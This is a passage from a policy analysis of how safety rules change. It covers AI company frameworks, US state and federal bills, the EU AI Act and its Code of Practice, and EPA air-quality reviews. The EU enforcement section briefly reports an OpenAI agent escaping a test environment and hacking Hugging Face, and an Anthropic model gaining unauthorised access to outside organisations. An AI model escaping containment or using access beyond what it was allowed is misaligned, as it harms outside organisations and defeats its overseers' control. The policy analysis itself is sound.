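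Both numbers measure a model's behavior, which a developer can improve with training or filters, rather than how dangerous the model would be if those safeguards failed. An earlier draft of xAI's framework included capability thresholds. Grok 4, released in July 2025, exceeded the draft's thresholds for cyberattacks, and the final version a month later left them out. The timing does not prove that xAI dropped the thresholds because Grok 4 exceeded them. Under a law like SB 53, xAI would have had to justify removing thresholds from a published framework, but could still have removed them.

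OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 relies much more on judgement than xAI's framework does. It describes its High and Critical capability levels in words. An internal Safety Advisory Group studies the evidence and makes a recommendation, and the company's leaders decide. An attorney general would find it much harder to prove that OpenAI had misjudged a model than to prove that xAI's model had answered one restricted query in ten.

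Judgement can also lead a company to act earlier, as when OpenAI restricted its work on Astra. A fixed test score might not have prompted the restriction. California law already required OpenAI to follow its framework by then, but outsiders cannot tell whether the law influenced the decision.

SaferAI graded xAI at 16% overall and OpenAI at 33%. The gap was smaller for analysing risks and setting thresholds, where xAI scored 21% and OpenAI 28%. Stating a numerical threshold was not enough for a good grade, partly because Stelling and colleagues also wanted an explanation of why it would keep the risk acceptable.

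### Alleged breaches

Companies have faced at least two accusations of breaking their own frameworks. Stelling and colleagues note that xAI released Grok 4 without a model card, the document in which developers usually report test results, although the company had committed to sharing its evaluations. The release came before SB 53 took effect, so the main penalty was criticism.

In February 2026, a month after SB 53 took effect, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had violated the law by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. OpenAI was treating the model as High in cybersecurity. The Midas Project said that OpenAI's Preparedness Framework therefore required safeguards against the model deceiving people or undermining their control, and that OpenAI had not put them in place.

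OpenAI replied that the framework required these safeguards only if a model also had long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It said indirect tests and its own experts had found no such ability in GPT-5.3-Codex. It acknowledged that the framework's wording was ambiguous but said it was confident it had complied with the law. California's attorney general's office told Fortune that it could neither confirm nor deny an investigation.

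OpenAI's reading may well be what it meant when it wrote the framework. But the company wrote the ambiguous sentence, interpreted it and ran the tests that decided whether the safeguards were necessary. An auditor like those Illinois will require could have given an independent opinion, but would have had to interpret the same sentence. Stelling and colleagues observe that the law is still unclear about what counts as violating a framework. Until a court or regulator settles the question, ambiguous wording will help developers defend themselves against claims that they violated their frameworks.

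### A minimum standard for frameworks

Members of Congress have proposed to fill some of these gaps. The main bill is the House's *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Representatives Jay Obernolte (R-California) and Lori Trahan (D-Massachusetts) introduced in July. It was before the House Energy and Commerce Committee in September.

The bill would keep the duty to publish and follow a framework, but a new Under Secretary of Commerce would set minimum requirements for what it must contain and review them at least once a year, so a developer could no longer protect itself by writing less. The bill would also raise the maximum fine to $1 million per violation per day, so a 90-day violation could cost up to $90 million.

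It uses the same compute threshold as the states but adds a spending test to the revenue test. A large developer would have revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years. This would include a company that spends heavily on research before it has much to sell, which the states' $500 million revenue threshold would miss. Very large developers, with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in AI spending over the same period, would have further duties.

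Officials could raise these thresholds by regulation but could not lower them. At least every two years, the Under Secretary would have to decide whether an increase was justified and publish the reasons. The bill requires the Under Secretary to consider advances in algorithms, which could justify lowering the compute threshold if smaller training runs became dangerous, but only Congress could lower it. The revision procedure is good, but officials could use it only to release companies from their duties.

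### Licensing the evaluators

The FRONTIER Act would require all large developers to have a yearly audit of whether they followed their frameworks, much as Illinois does. Only very large developers would also need a licensed evaluator to judge whether their safety practices were adequate, according to Policy Gradients, a newsletter from the Foundation for American Innovation.

To get a licence, an evaluator would have to demonstrate its independence from the AI industry and submit a plan for its tests, including how it would keep them up to date. The Under Secretary could withdraw the licence if new technology made the evaluator's methods obsolete. An evaluator could also lose its licence if a model it had verified proved to have inadequate safeguards, unless it had identified the problem and recommended a sufficient remedy that the developer failed to carry out. Developers would still choose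 which evaluator to hire, but an evaluator known for easy approvals would risk its business.

The evaluator would judge whether a model's expected benefits outweighed its catastrophic risk, considering both the probability and the magnitude of harm. The review would therefore cover substance as well as paperwork, but the standard is loose. On a simple reading, a 1% chance of $1 trillion in damage is an expected loss of $10 billion, so a model expected to bring $100 billion in benefits would pass. Many people would want a stricter limit on a risk of that size.

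Anthropic has circulated a weaker alternative. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), evaluators under the draft would register with the Commerce Department and periodically assess companies and their models. Companies could pay the evaluators as long as the payment did not depend on the results. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, notes that the evaluators would not need a licence and could certify themselves. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI predicted that evaluators would compete to offer the cheapest and least troublesome audits.

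His prediction is plausible, since companies would choose their own evaluators and nobody could disqualify a lenient one. But strict licensing could leave developers with almost nobody to hire, at least at first, because METR is small and few other organisations have both the expertise and the independence to do this work.

### What the government must show to block a model

Unlike the three state laws, both federal proposals provide a way to stop a dangerous model. Both make the government prove its case, as the Toxic Substances Control Act did for chemicals already on sale, but they differ over whether it must do so before or after stopping the model.

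| | FRONTIER Act | Anthropic's draft |
|---|---|---|
| Who can block a model | The Secretary of Commerce | A federal court, if the Commerce Department asks |
| What the government must show | The model presents an imminent catastrophic risk | The model poses a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people |
| When a court becomes involved | After the order, if the developer challenges it | Before the order |

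According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), the FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary issue a provisional order on a preliminary judgement, usually after giving the developer notice and a chance to fix the problem. This order would expire after 45 days. A final order would need a written finding and would last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it only with a new finding. The developer could demand a quick hearing, where the Secretary would have to justify the order, and could then go to court.

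Under Anthropic's draft, Commerce would have to make its own detailed case even if an evaluator had reported an imminent danger. Hashim reports that the judge would decide every question without deferring to Commerce or the evaluator, and would have to consider how blocking the model would harm the developer, users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objected that the draft did not tell the judge to consider the harm from leaving the model available.

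A company has good reason to fear an official who can shut down its product on a preliminary judgement, especially if the official might act for political reasons. The FRONTIER Act limits this danger by making the orders short-lived and subject to court review. Anthropic's draft gives companies stronger protection, but people could keep using a dangerous model while a judge considered the evidence. If the developer had published the weights, a later order could not recover the copies.

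Both proposals would also override the three state laws on frontier safety. The FRONTIER Act would at least replace them with rules that officials could update. Under Anthropic's draft, Commerce could never set standards for evaluators or define what counts as a safe model, so any stronger rule or correction to the procedure would need another act of Congress.

Anthropic told Politico that the draft contained sensible policies it had supported since June. After the criticism, its head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, said the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and the company would revise it. He suggested future proposals would address some of the other objections.

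## The EU AI Act: a compute threshold that officials can change and a code of evaluation duties

The European Commission can already block a dangerous AI model in the EU, while Congress is still debating who should have that power in the United States. Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to inspect general-purpose models, restrict access to them and fine their providers, as Stan reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026).

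The EU AI Act divides decisions differently from the American laws. Legislators wrote the main duties into the Act, and Commission officials can change the compute threshold that helps determine which models are subject to the heaviest duties. Companies set their own criteria for acceptable risk.

### Which models the heaviest duties cover

The heaviest duties apply to general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning models that could cause large-scale harm because their capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Capabilities are hard to compare, so the Act uses training compute as a proxy. *Article 51*, in the European Commission's online text, presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP.

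The legal test therefore becomes more demanding as the best models improve, while the compute threshold stays at 10^25 FLOP unless officials change it. A model trained with that much compute was close to the best in 2023. A new model trained with the same compute in late 2026 probably isn't, but its provider still has to persuade the Commission of that.

*Article 52* gives a provider two weeks to notify the Commission after crossing the threshold or learning that it will. The provider can argue at the same time that its model is an exception. The argument must rest on the model's capabilities (Technology's Legal Edge, *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models*, 2025). Poor benchmark scores might therefore be enough, but not promised safeguards. The Commission decides whether to accept the argument, although its *General FAQ* acknowledges that only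 the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, either on its own initiative or after a warning from a panel of independent scientists. An annex to the Act lists what the Commission should consider, including the model's size, training data, benchmark results and number of users. The provider of a designated model can ask for a reassessment after six months if it has new reasons.

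Compute thus serves only as a first filter, as Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung recommended. Anderljung later helped lead the drafting of the EU's code of practice.

### How officials can change the number

Article 51 requires the Commission to amend the threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art, for example after improvements in algorithms or hardware. The Commission does this through a delegated act, which changes a detail of a law without new legislation. Article 97 sets out the procedure.

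1. The Commission consults experts chosen by the member states.
2. It adopts the change and notifies the European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments.
3. Either body can object within three months, and either can extend that period by another three.
4. If neither objects, the change takes effect. It can take effect sooner if both tell the Commission that they will not object.

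Parliament can block a change to the threshold by a majority of all its members, and the Council by a qualified majority, but neither can rewrite it. Either can also revoke the Commission's power to make such changes. Unlike US officials under the FRONTIER Act, the Commission could lower the threshold as well as raise it.

It had done neither by late July 2026, when the official text still set the threshold at 10^25, and no proposal to change it appears to have followed by December. That text already included the Digital Omnibus on AI, a package of amendments to the Act. Uuk (2026) notes in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* that the EU had also delayed important rules for high-risk AI systems. Legislators thus revised parts of the Act that were formally harder to change than the threshold, which officials left alone.

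The threshold is already a hundred times below the leading models, and most of that gap comes from the Commission not starting the procedure rather than from the procedure's length. OpenAI's GPT-4, released in March 2023, took roughly 2 × 10^25 FLOP to train, by outside estimates. By late 2026 the leading models had reached about 10^27, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*. Training compute therefore grew about fifty times in under four years, or roughly three times a year. At that rate, it would grow by a factor of √3, or about 1.7, over a six-month objection period.

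### How 10^25 has aged

When negotiators agreed on the Act in December 2023, very few models were above the threshold, chiefly GPT-4 and Google's Gemini Ultra. A year later, in *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act*, the European Commission (2024) still said that "a handful of companies" developed models with systemic risk, and it put the cost of training one at tens of millions of euros.

The research group Epoch AI had identified more than 30 models above 10^25 FLOP by June 2025, and found that developers had announced about two a month during 2024. At that pace, the total would have reached about 65 by December 2026. This extrapolation may be too low because developers' budgets have grown.

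Iyngkarran Kumar and Sam Manning forecast in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) that 103 to 306 models would exceed the threshold by the end of 2028. They also considered a relative threshold, which covers any model trained with at least a tenth of the compute of the largest training run so far. They forecast that it would cover a median of 14 to 16 new models a year through 2028.

A relative threshold would keep up with the industry without revision. But it would also release a developer from its duties for a model because a competitor had trained a larger one, even though the first model was as dangerous as before. Companies often keep their training compute secret, so regulators would need reliable reports from whoever had the largest run.

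The threshold may also be too high to catch small, efficient models, even though it is now too low to single out the largest ones. Researchers at Epoch estimated in 2024 that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance in language models was halving about every eight months. At that rate, the compute needed halves 4.5 times in three years, so a developer could then match a 10^25 FLOP model with about 4 × 10^23 FLOP. Raising the threshold would help single out the largest models, but more of the efficient ones would fall below it.

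Developers and users can also improve a model's results after training by using more compute to let it reason for longer, or to make many attempts at a problem and keep the best. The Act counts compute used to improve a model before release, including for fine-tuning and generating synthetic training data, but not compute used to run the finished model. A model trained with 8 × 10^24 FLOP might therefore outperform one above the threshold if it used much more compute on each answer. The Act's presumption of systemic risk would not apply to that model, so the Commission would have to notice it and designate it.

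### The duties in the Act and the Code

Under the Act, the main duties of providers of these models are to evaluate them, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft and attack. The details are in the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published on July 10, 2025.

Signing the Code is voluntary, but companies must meet the Act's duties whether or not they sign. Those that follow the Code can use it to demonstrate compliance, and others must do so another way. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) is the part of the Code that covers systemic risk.

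A company must complete a full risk assessment before it puts a model on the market. It identifies the risks, analyses them and decides whether they are acceptable. If they are not, it adds safeguards and repeats the assessment. Every assessment must cover four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of human control; large cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of people.

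The tests have to be at least state of the art, and the testers must try as hard to bring out a model's abilities as a plausible attacker would. Testers should have access to the version with the fewest safeguards. The Code suggests at least 20 business days for most evaluations, which guards against companies giving testers too little time.

The company then sends a model report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules. In it, the company must explain why the risks are acceptable and what would invalidate that explanation. It must also include at least five randomly chosen samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, so that officials don't see only examples the company chose. Companies generally update the reports on their most capable models every six months, and sooner if something undermines their reasoning. A large increase in the compute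 used to run a model can trigger an early update, so the Code partly corrects the weakness in the Act's threshold, but only for models that the Act already covers.

The AI Office normally receives the report by the time the model goes on sale. If the Office considers a company to be acting in good faith, the company can send a shorter interim report and deliver the full one up to 15 business days later. The Code does not require the company to wait for approval in either case.

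For serious incidents, the deadline depends on the harm.

| What the model contributed to | Deadline for the first report |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including the theft or escape of a model's weights | 5 days |
| A death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental rights | 15 days |

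The reporting deadline runs from when the company learns that its model was involved. The theft of a model's weights counts as a serious incident even if it injures nobody, whereas the three US state laws would not count a theft that injured nobody.

### Companies decide what risk is acceptable

Under the Code, a company may develop, sell or use a model only if it has determined that the systemic risks are acceptable. The company writes and applies the criteria for that decision, so the rule is less strict than it looks.

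The company must describe the safeguards it would need at each capability tier it has chosen. It must leave a safety margin for mistakes in its tests and for safeguards that fail. It must also estimate when it will reach the next tier. The Code does not specify how dangerous any tier may be, so two companies with equally capable models could both follow it and reach opposite decisions.

CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, replies to critics of this freedom that the company has to choose its criteria in advance, so it can't simply look at a finished model and declare the risk acceptable. This does constrain the company, and it gives the AI Office criteria to hold the company to.

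However, a company can revise its criteria later. It must record how and why it did so and give the AI Office the unredacted new version within five business days of approving it. The Code doesn't require a waiting period between a revision and a release. Anthropic narrowed its security standard days before the standard first applied. A signatory could do something similar if it thought the AI Office would accept its explanation.

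The AI Office can reject the explanation, which no official can do under the US state laws. Companies also have to interpret the Code in light of its purpose, which is to reduce systemic risk. They can therefore set their own criteria only as far as the AI Office allows, but the office has to understand the evidence well enough to object.

### When a company can skip outside evaluation

Signatories must evaluate their own models and, with two exceptions, have outsiders evaluate them too. The outsiders must be financially and operationally independent of the company and have relevant expertise and good security.

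One exception to the outside evaluation requirement covers a model that is similarly safe to, or safer than, an earlier one. The new model cannot score higher than the earlier one on simple benchmarks, except for minor increases that do not materially raise the risk. The company must also see no new way for the model to cause a catastrophe. Without this exception, every small variant would need a new outside evaluation.

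The exception could still let risk build up gradually. A model that passes the full internal assessment can serve as the reference for the next one, even if no outsider tested it. If a company made ten releases, each scoring 2% higher than the one before, the last would score about 22% higher than the original model. The AI Office could object that the total increase was material, but each comparison might look harmless. A model released before the Code came out can also serve as a reference without having gone through the Code's assessment.

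The other exception applies when a company looks early for qualified evaluators and cannot appoint any. The Code gives a public call open for 20 business days as an example of a sufficient search. A company that uses this exception must account for the missing evaluation when it judges the risk. Few organisations can do this work, so the exception may apply often.

Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, found that external evaluators often get limited access, little information and little time. They criticise the Code for calling for appropriate access without specifying what that means. The 20-day guideline helps with the lack of time, but the company still has a lot of control over what evaluators see.

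### Who signed and who can change the rules

By September 2026, 21 companies had signed the whole Code, according to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. They include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta and the Chinese developers Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot are not on the list.

The Act directs the AI Office to encourage and help with reviews of the Code, particularly as technical standards emerge, but sets no date for one. Some of the Code's requirements depend on the "state of the art", so they can change without a review or any edit to the text. For example, a test that satisfied the Code in 2025 may not satisfy it in 2027.

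Interpretation can also change what the Code requires. The AI Office chairs a taskforce of signatories that tries to apply the Code consistently. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), published in October, turns the commitment about who manages risk inside a company into a list of priorities and a detailed checklist. The Code suggests, for example, that the executive who monitors systemic risk should not also run research or product development. US courts similarly changed the force of the National Environmental Policy Act by interpreting its unchanged text.

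| Rule | Who can change it | What limits the change |
|---|---|---|
| Duties in the Act | Parliament and Council, after a Commission proposal | The ordinary process for EU laws |
| 10^25 FLOP threshold | Commission | Parliament or Council can block it |
| Code of Practice | The AI Office organises reviews | Companies can refuse to sign |
| Criteria for acceptable risk | Each company | It must explain changes to the AI Office, which can challenge them |

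The EU AI Act is the closest of the four AI cases to procedural entrenchment. Under the Act, a company can't repeal its duty to evaluate and report, whereas Anthropic could repeal its own. The company can still revise its risk criteria through a procedure that an outside authority supervises. The compute threshold is a weaker example of procedural entrenchment in practice, since officials have had the power to revise it but have not done so.

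### The first four months of enforcement

The Commission can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €10 billion could face a fine of up to €300 million, compared with $1 million per violation in California.

The AI Office started with few people to use these powers, with 36 staff in its evaluation unit, as Stan reported in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026). Draft procedural rules would help by letting the Commission appoint independent experts and require access to a model's source code and weights, according to the law firm CMS.

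On August 24 the office sent its first formal requests for information to providers of general-purpose models, with extra questions for those whose models posed systemic risk. The office also opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers and appointed a lead scientific adviser, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

Two incidents soon tested the rules. An OpenAI agent had escaped from a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, and an Anthropic model had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. On September 11 Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said the Act was no longer "just a set of rules on paper" and pointed out that the Commission could recall a model in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

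In October the Commission's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, disclosed that the AI Office had sent requests covering security, external evaluation and monitoring. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) relays a Euronews report that the office had found the documents volunteered by OpenAI and Anthropic to be insufficient. In November the Commission asked both companies for more information, including how many incidents had occurred and how they had changed their safety practices in response.

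It is unclear how much power the Commission has over such incidents. Uuk summarises New York Times reporting that the Act generally exempts testing before a model's release, which made it unclear whether the Act covered the Hugging Face breach. Andrš (2026) argues in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* that the Act may still cover models a company never releases to the public. The Code explicitly covers development and internal use, but a company that hasn't signed it could dispute that the Act does. This uncertainty is serious because a model that escapes during testing can do harm before any customer has used it.

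### Critics of the number and the paperwork

David Sacks, a former adviser to the Trump administration, objected on November 30 to a proposed US threshold of 10^25 FLOP. He pointed out that this was about a hundredth of the compute used to train the leading models and argued that the threshold could burden smaller developers and help their richer competitors. The same objection applies to the EU's threshold.

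The EU's rules partly reduce the burden of a low threshold. A provider can contest the presumption, small companies can write less detailed reports, and a model no riskier than an earlier one can avoid outside evaluation. Complying with a threshold that is too low also mostly takes time and money, while one that is too high could let a dangerous model escape the rules. But a low threshold has a drawback for safety too, because an office with about 40 safety staff will have to read reports on dozens of models well behind the best. Raising the threshold while designating unusually capable models below it would let the staff concentrate on the greatest risks, provided they could find those models.

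Other critics focus on the Code. When Meta refused to sign in July 2025, its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, argued that the Code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. Some of the Code's measures are more specific than anything in the Act. A company that dislikes them can comply with the Act in another way, but it then has to persuade the AI Office that its method is good enough.

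Safety advocates worry that companies will satisfy the Code too easily. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) is a template for the kind of document the Code requires, but METR warned that it did not believe the template would reduce risks to acceptable levels. If people who know the Code well can write such a document and still consider it inadequate, a company could do so too, without disclosing its doubts.

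*The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports a related criticism from a November open letter to EU leaders. The signatories, including the computer scientist Stuart Russell, objected that the most demanding duties depend on companies' own declarations. They asked the EU to build the capacity to check claims about compute and test results, and the Commission to follow its information requests with evaluations and, if necessary, fines or removal from the market. The Commission already has the legal power to do most of this, so a lack of staff and technical skill may be the larger obstacle.

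The public evidence so far shows that the rules have changed what companies write. OpenAI produced its governance framework partly to comply with European law, and companies have had to answer the AI Office's questions. No clear public example shows a company delaying or changing a model because of the Act. Model reports could show whether this has happened, because the Code requires companies to describe in them how they decided to proceed and whether outside evaluators influenced the decision. But companies send the full reports to the AI Office, and have to publish summaries only where that is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk.

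## US air quality standards: a review every five years and limits that move

The US Clean Air Act has a longer and more public record than the EU's AI rules. Since 1977 it has required the Environmental Protection Agency to review its limits on common air pollutants at least every five years. The agency must publish its reasons each time and has had to defend many of them in court.

### How EPA sets a limit

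Section 109 of the Act requires the EPA Administrator to set concentration limits that are "requisite to protect the public health" with an adequate margin of safety, but it does not specify the limits itself. The limits cover six pollutants, including ozone, lead and particulate matter. The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court that hears challenges to these limits, sets out the procedure in *Commonwealth of Kentucky v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2026).

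1. EPA assesses the latest research on what the pollutant does to people.
2. An independent scientific committee reviews the research and the existing limit, and recommends any changes.
3. EPA proposes a limit and takes public comments. If its proposal differs from the committee's advice in any important respect, it must explain why.
4. The Administrator makes the final decision and must again explain any such difference.
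5. States, companies and health groups can challenge the decision in the D.C. Circuit.

Under the U.S. Code (2011), the committee has seven members, including at least one physician, one member of the National Academy of Sciences and one person from a state air pollution agency.

The health test rules out some reasons for choosing a limit, but it does not determine what the limit should be. In 2001 the Supreme Court held that EPA may not consider costs when it sets a limit, although states can consider them later when they decide how to meet it. Ozone and fine particles have no known safe level, so a limit that removed all risk would be zero. The Administrator therefore has to judge which effects are serious and certain enough to prevent. The court defers heavily to EPA on the science but decides for itself what the law means.

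Only Congress can change the test, the five-year cycle or the duty to explain, but the Administrator can change the limits, and can do so early if the scientific evidence changes.

### Six late reviews

EPA first set a separate limit for fine particles, those no more than 2.5 micrometres across, in 1997. It has since lowered the annual limit twice and the ozone limit twice.

| Pollutant | Decision | Limit | Time since previous decision | Court-backed deadline? |
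|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine particles (micrograms per cubic metre, annual average) | 1997 | 15 | First limit | Yes |
| | 2006 | 15 (kept) | 9 years | Yes |
| | 2012 | 12 | 6 years | Yes |
| | 2020 | 12 (kept) | 8 years | No |
| | 2024 | 9 | 3 years | No, early revision |
| Ozone (parts per million, eight-hour average) | 1997 | 0.08 | 4 years | No |
| | 2008 | 0.075 | Almost 11 years | Yes |
| | 2015 | 0.070 | 7½ years | Yes |
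| | 2020 | 0.070 (kept) | Just over 5 years | No |

None of the six regular reviews after 1997 finished within five years, and they took almost eight years on average. Although the limits have trended downward, EPA loosened an earlier ozone limit, measured over one hour, from 0.08 to 0.12 parts per million in 1979.

The Act allows any person to sue EPA for failing to perform a mandatory duty, and health and environmental groups have done so repeatedly. EPA signed the 2012 particle limit on December 14 and the 2015 ozone limit on October 1, each on the last day the court allowed. Without the lawsuits, both decisions would very likely have come later.

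A federal appeals court ruled in 1989, in a case about sulphur dioxide, that a judge can order EPA to make a decision but cannot dictate what it decides. Even a successful lawsuit takes time, because groups that sue have to wait until EPA misses its deadline and then argue or negotiate over a schedule. As a result, reviews have happened closer to every eight years than every five.

Anthropic lengthened the interval between its evaluations, but EPA could not do the same with its reviews. The agency missed its deadlines by years, but the requirement to review the standards every five years stayed in the Clean Air Act, and people kept suing over it.

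People have good reason to fight over the limits. The law firm Jenner & Block's overview, *NAAQS* (2026), points out that the limits affect whether companies can build new plants or expand old ones. The firm was still writing about stalled reviews in April 2026.

### The 2008 ozone limit

In the review that ended in 2008, the committee unanimously recommended an ozone limit between 0.060 and 0.070 parts per million. It said "overwhelming scientific evidence" supported going no higher than 0.070 (quoted in Lazarus, 2013). The Administrator, Stephen Johnson, set the limit at 0.075.

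Much of the disagreement was about a few small experiments. The physiologist William Adams had asked 30 healthy young adults to exercise for 6.6 hours while breathing different amounts of ozone. Some had weaker lung function even at 0.060 parts per million. The committee was concerned that children and people with asthma would react more strongly than these volunteers. Johnson thought the experiments were too limited to be decisive and gave more weight to the firmer evidence of harm at 0.080.

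Mississippi and industry groups challenged the new limit in court as too strict, while other states and environmental groups challenged it as too lax. The D.C. Circuit (2013) upheld the health limit against both challenges in *Mississippi v. EPA*.

The court accepted Johnson's departure from the committee's advice partly because the committee had not made clear the basis for its ceiling of 0.070. The ceiling might have been a scientific finding that people would probably be harmed at that level, or a judgement about how much safety margin to leave. EPA would have needed a better reason to depart from a scientific finding than from a judgement about the margin, which the Act leaves to the Administrator. The committee might have constrained EPA more if it had separated its scientific findings from its judgements about the margin.

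The Act also requires a second limit to protect public welfare, which includes crops and forests. EPA had set it at 0.075, the same as the health limit. The court sent this limit back because EPA had not determined how much protection plants needed. In 2015 EPA again used the health limit for plants, with a longer explanation, and in 2019 the court sent that back too. By then the plant limit had fallen to 0.070 along with the health limit, but having to explain itself twice had not led EPA to set a different limit for plants.

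A timeline by the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2013), a business lobby, shows how slow this form of review can be. The first petition was filed in May 2008, and the ruling came in July 2013. In between, a new Administrator announced that EPA would reconsider the limit. In September 2011 President Obama asked the agency to drop the plan, citing the burden of regulation and the regular review due in 2013. Although EPA could not consider costs when setting a limit, it did not have to set a new one before that review.

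EPA adopted 0.070 in 2015, more than seven years after Johnson had rejected it. The procedure had not made him follow his scientists, but it probably made keeping 0.08 harder, since he would have had to defend an even larger gap between the limit and their unanimous advice.

### An explanation that failed

EPA did worse in court over its 2006 decision on fine particles. The committee had advised lowering the annual limit from 15 to 13 or 14, but the agency kept it at 15. In *American Farm Bureau Federation v. EPA* (2009), the D.C. Circuit found that EPA had not adequately explained why that limit would protect children and other vulnerable people, or why it was strict enough given the evidence on short-term exposure.

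The court left the old limit in force and told EPA to reconsider. In 2012 the agency lowered it to 12, below the range the committee had recommended six years earlier. New studies had come out and the next regular review was under way, so the ruling was not the only cause. The ruling is still good evidence that the procedure affected a decision, because EPA could no longer rely on its old reasons for keeping 15.

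### Changing the advisers

The law calls the scientific committee independent, but the Administrator appoints its members. An Administrator who expects unwelcome advice could therefore avoid it by choosing members likely to give different advice.

In October 2017 EPA barred scientists who held its research grants from serving on its advisory committees. Grant holders might want to please the agency, but the rule excluded many of the leading researchers on air pollution while still allowing scientists who worked for regulated companies to serve. Courts rejected the ban in 2020, after the committee had given its advice on particles.

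In 2018 EPA dismissed the specialist panel that was helping the committee with its particle review, and it chose not to form one for ozone. The law requires the seven-member committee but not the larger panels, which had supplied much of the expertise. In 2019 the committee said it lacked the expertise for the particle review and asked for the panel back. EPA instead gave it a group of consultants who answered written questions.

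With these changes in place, the agency finished both of its 2020 reviews without a court deadline. The ozone review came closer to the five-year target than any other in the table, so it would rank first if judged on timing alone.

The committee did not reach a consensus on particles. EPA's *Review of the National Ambient Air Quality Standards for Particulate Matter* (2020) kept the annual limit at 12. The next administration dismissed all seven committee members in 2021. The Administrator then selected seven members and appointed a new particle panel to support them, according to EPA's 2024 rule. All members of the new committee agreed that 12 was too high. A majority recommended 8 to 10, and a minority 10 to 11.

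New evidence and new committee members probably both contributed to the change in advice. Important studies had come out since the 2020 review, and the D.C. Circuit noted that one of the two people who served on both committees had gone from supporting a limit of 12 to rejecting it. But former members of the dismissed panel had met unofficially in 2019 and recommended 8 to 10, without the later studies. If EPA had kept that panel, the committee might have given it similar advice in time for the 2020 decision.

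The two Administrators also read the evidence differently. In 2020 EPA averaged the particle concentrations across a set of American studies and got 13.5, above the existing limit. Studies that found harm at lower concentrations can be missed in an average. In 2024 EPA looked at the lowest average concentration in any key American study, 9.3, and set the limit just below it, at 9. *EPA’s New Particulate Matter Standard* (2024), the record of an expert panel, describes this as the first time in over eight years that EPA had strengthened any national air quality standard.

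In January 2025 EPA dismissed the whole committee again, saying it wanted to reverse the previous administration's politicisation. Both parties have now replaced the entire committee, so a future Administrator will find it easier to do the same.

### An attempt to remove the 2024 limit without a review

Industry groups and a coalition of states had challenged the limit of 9 in court. After the 2024 election, EPA's new leaders said they would write a rule to replace it. In November 2025, EPA instead asked the court to annul the limit, in its *Respondents’ Motion for Vacatur*. This quicker route would have brought back the limit of 12 without a new scientific assessment, public comments or a published explanation from the agency. Vargas (2026), in *D.C. Circuit Upholds EPA’s 2024 Fine Particulate Matter Standard*, sees the motion as part of the administration's wider effort to avoid the full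 process for changing rules.

EPA now argued that its own rule was unlawful because the Act requires a "thorough review" every five years, and the agency had only updated its 2019 assessment before lowering the limit. The court replied that the word "thorough" appears in the sentence about regular reviews but not in the next one, which allows earlier revisions. Requiring a full review each time would also stop EPA from responding quickly to new science. EPA also argued that it should have considered costs, but the court noted that the agency had not addressed the main rulings against this.

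On June 26, 2026, the court unanimously upheld the limit. It added that 9 was not the only choice the evidence could support.

The ruling might also help an Administrator who wants a looser limit. The law firm Bracewell (2026) notes that EPA can now revisit existing limits early without the more extensive analysis. The agency would still have to satisfy the health test and give good reasons, and it would struggle to explain away a unanimous finding that 12 was inadequate. A new committee might make that easier by giving different advice.

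Meanwhile, EPA had been slow to apply the limit. States don't have to plan how to clean up their air until the agency names the areas that exceed the limit, which it must normally do within two years. EPA missed that deadline in February 2026. In July a federal court in California ordered it to name the areas by February 6, 2027, as the Center for Biological Diversity's *Court Orders EPA to Implement National Soot Standard* (2026) reports. The agency announced its intended approach on October 2, according to its *Particle Pollution Designations for the 2024 Revised Annual PM2.5 NAAQS*.

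*PM2.5 violations after D.C. Circuit ruling* (Jones, 2026) reports that EPA did this even though it said the limit should not be implemented. The measurements may still be disputed. Jones reports concerns that a common type of air monitor reads too high, and states can ask EPA to exclude some biased data. For a county just above 9, excluding data could matter as much as a small change to the limit.

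The business groups and 25 states have asked the Supreme Court to take the case. According to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), they filed petitions on August 28 asking whether EPA can revise a limit early without a thorough review and whether it must then consider costs. By November 17 there was no report that the Court had agreed to hear the case, and the limit of 9 remained in force.

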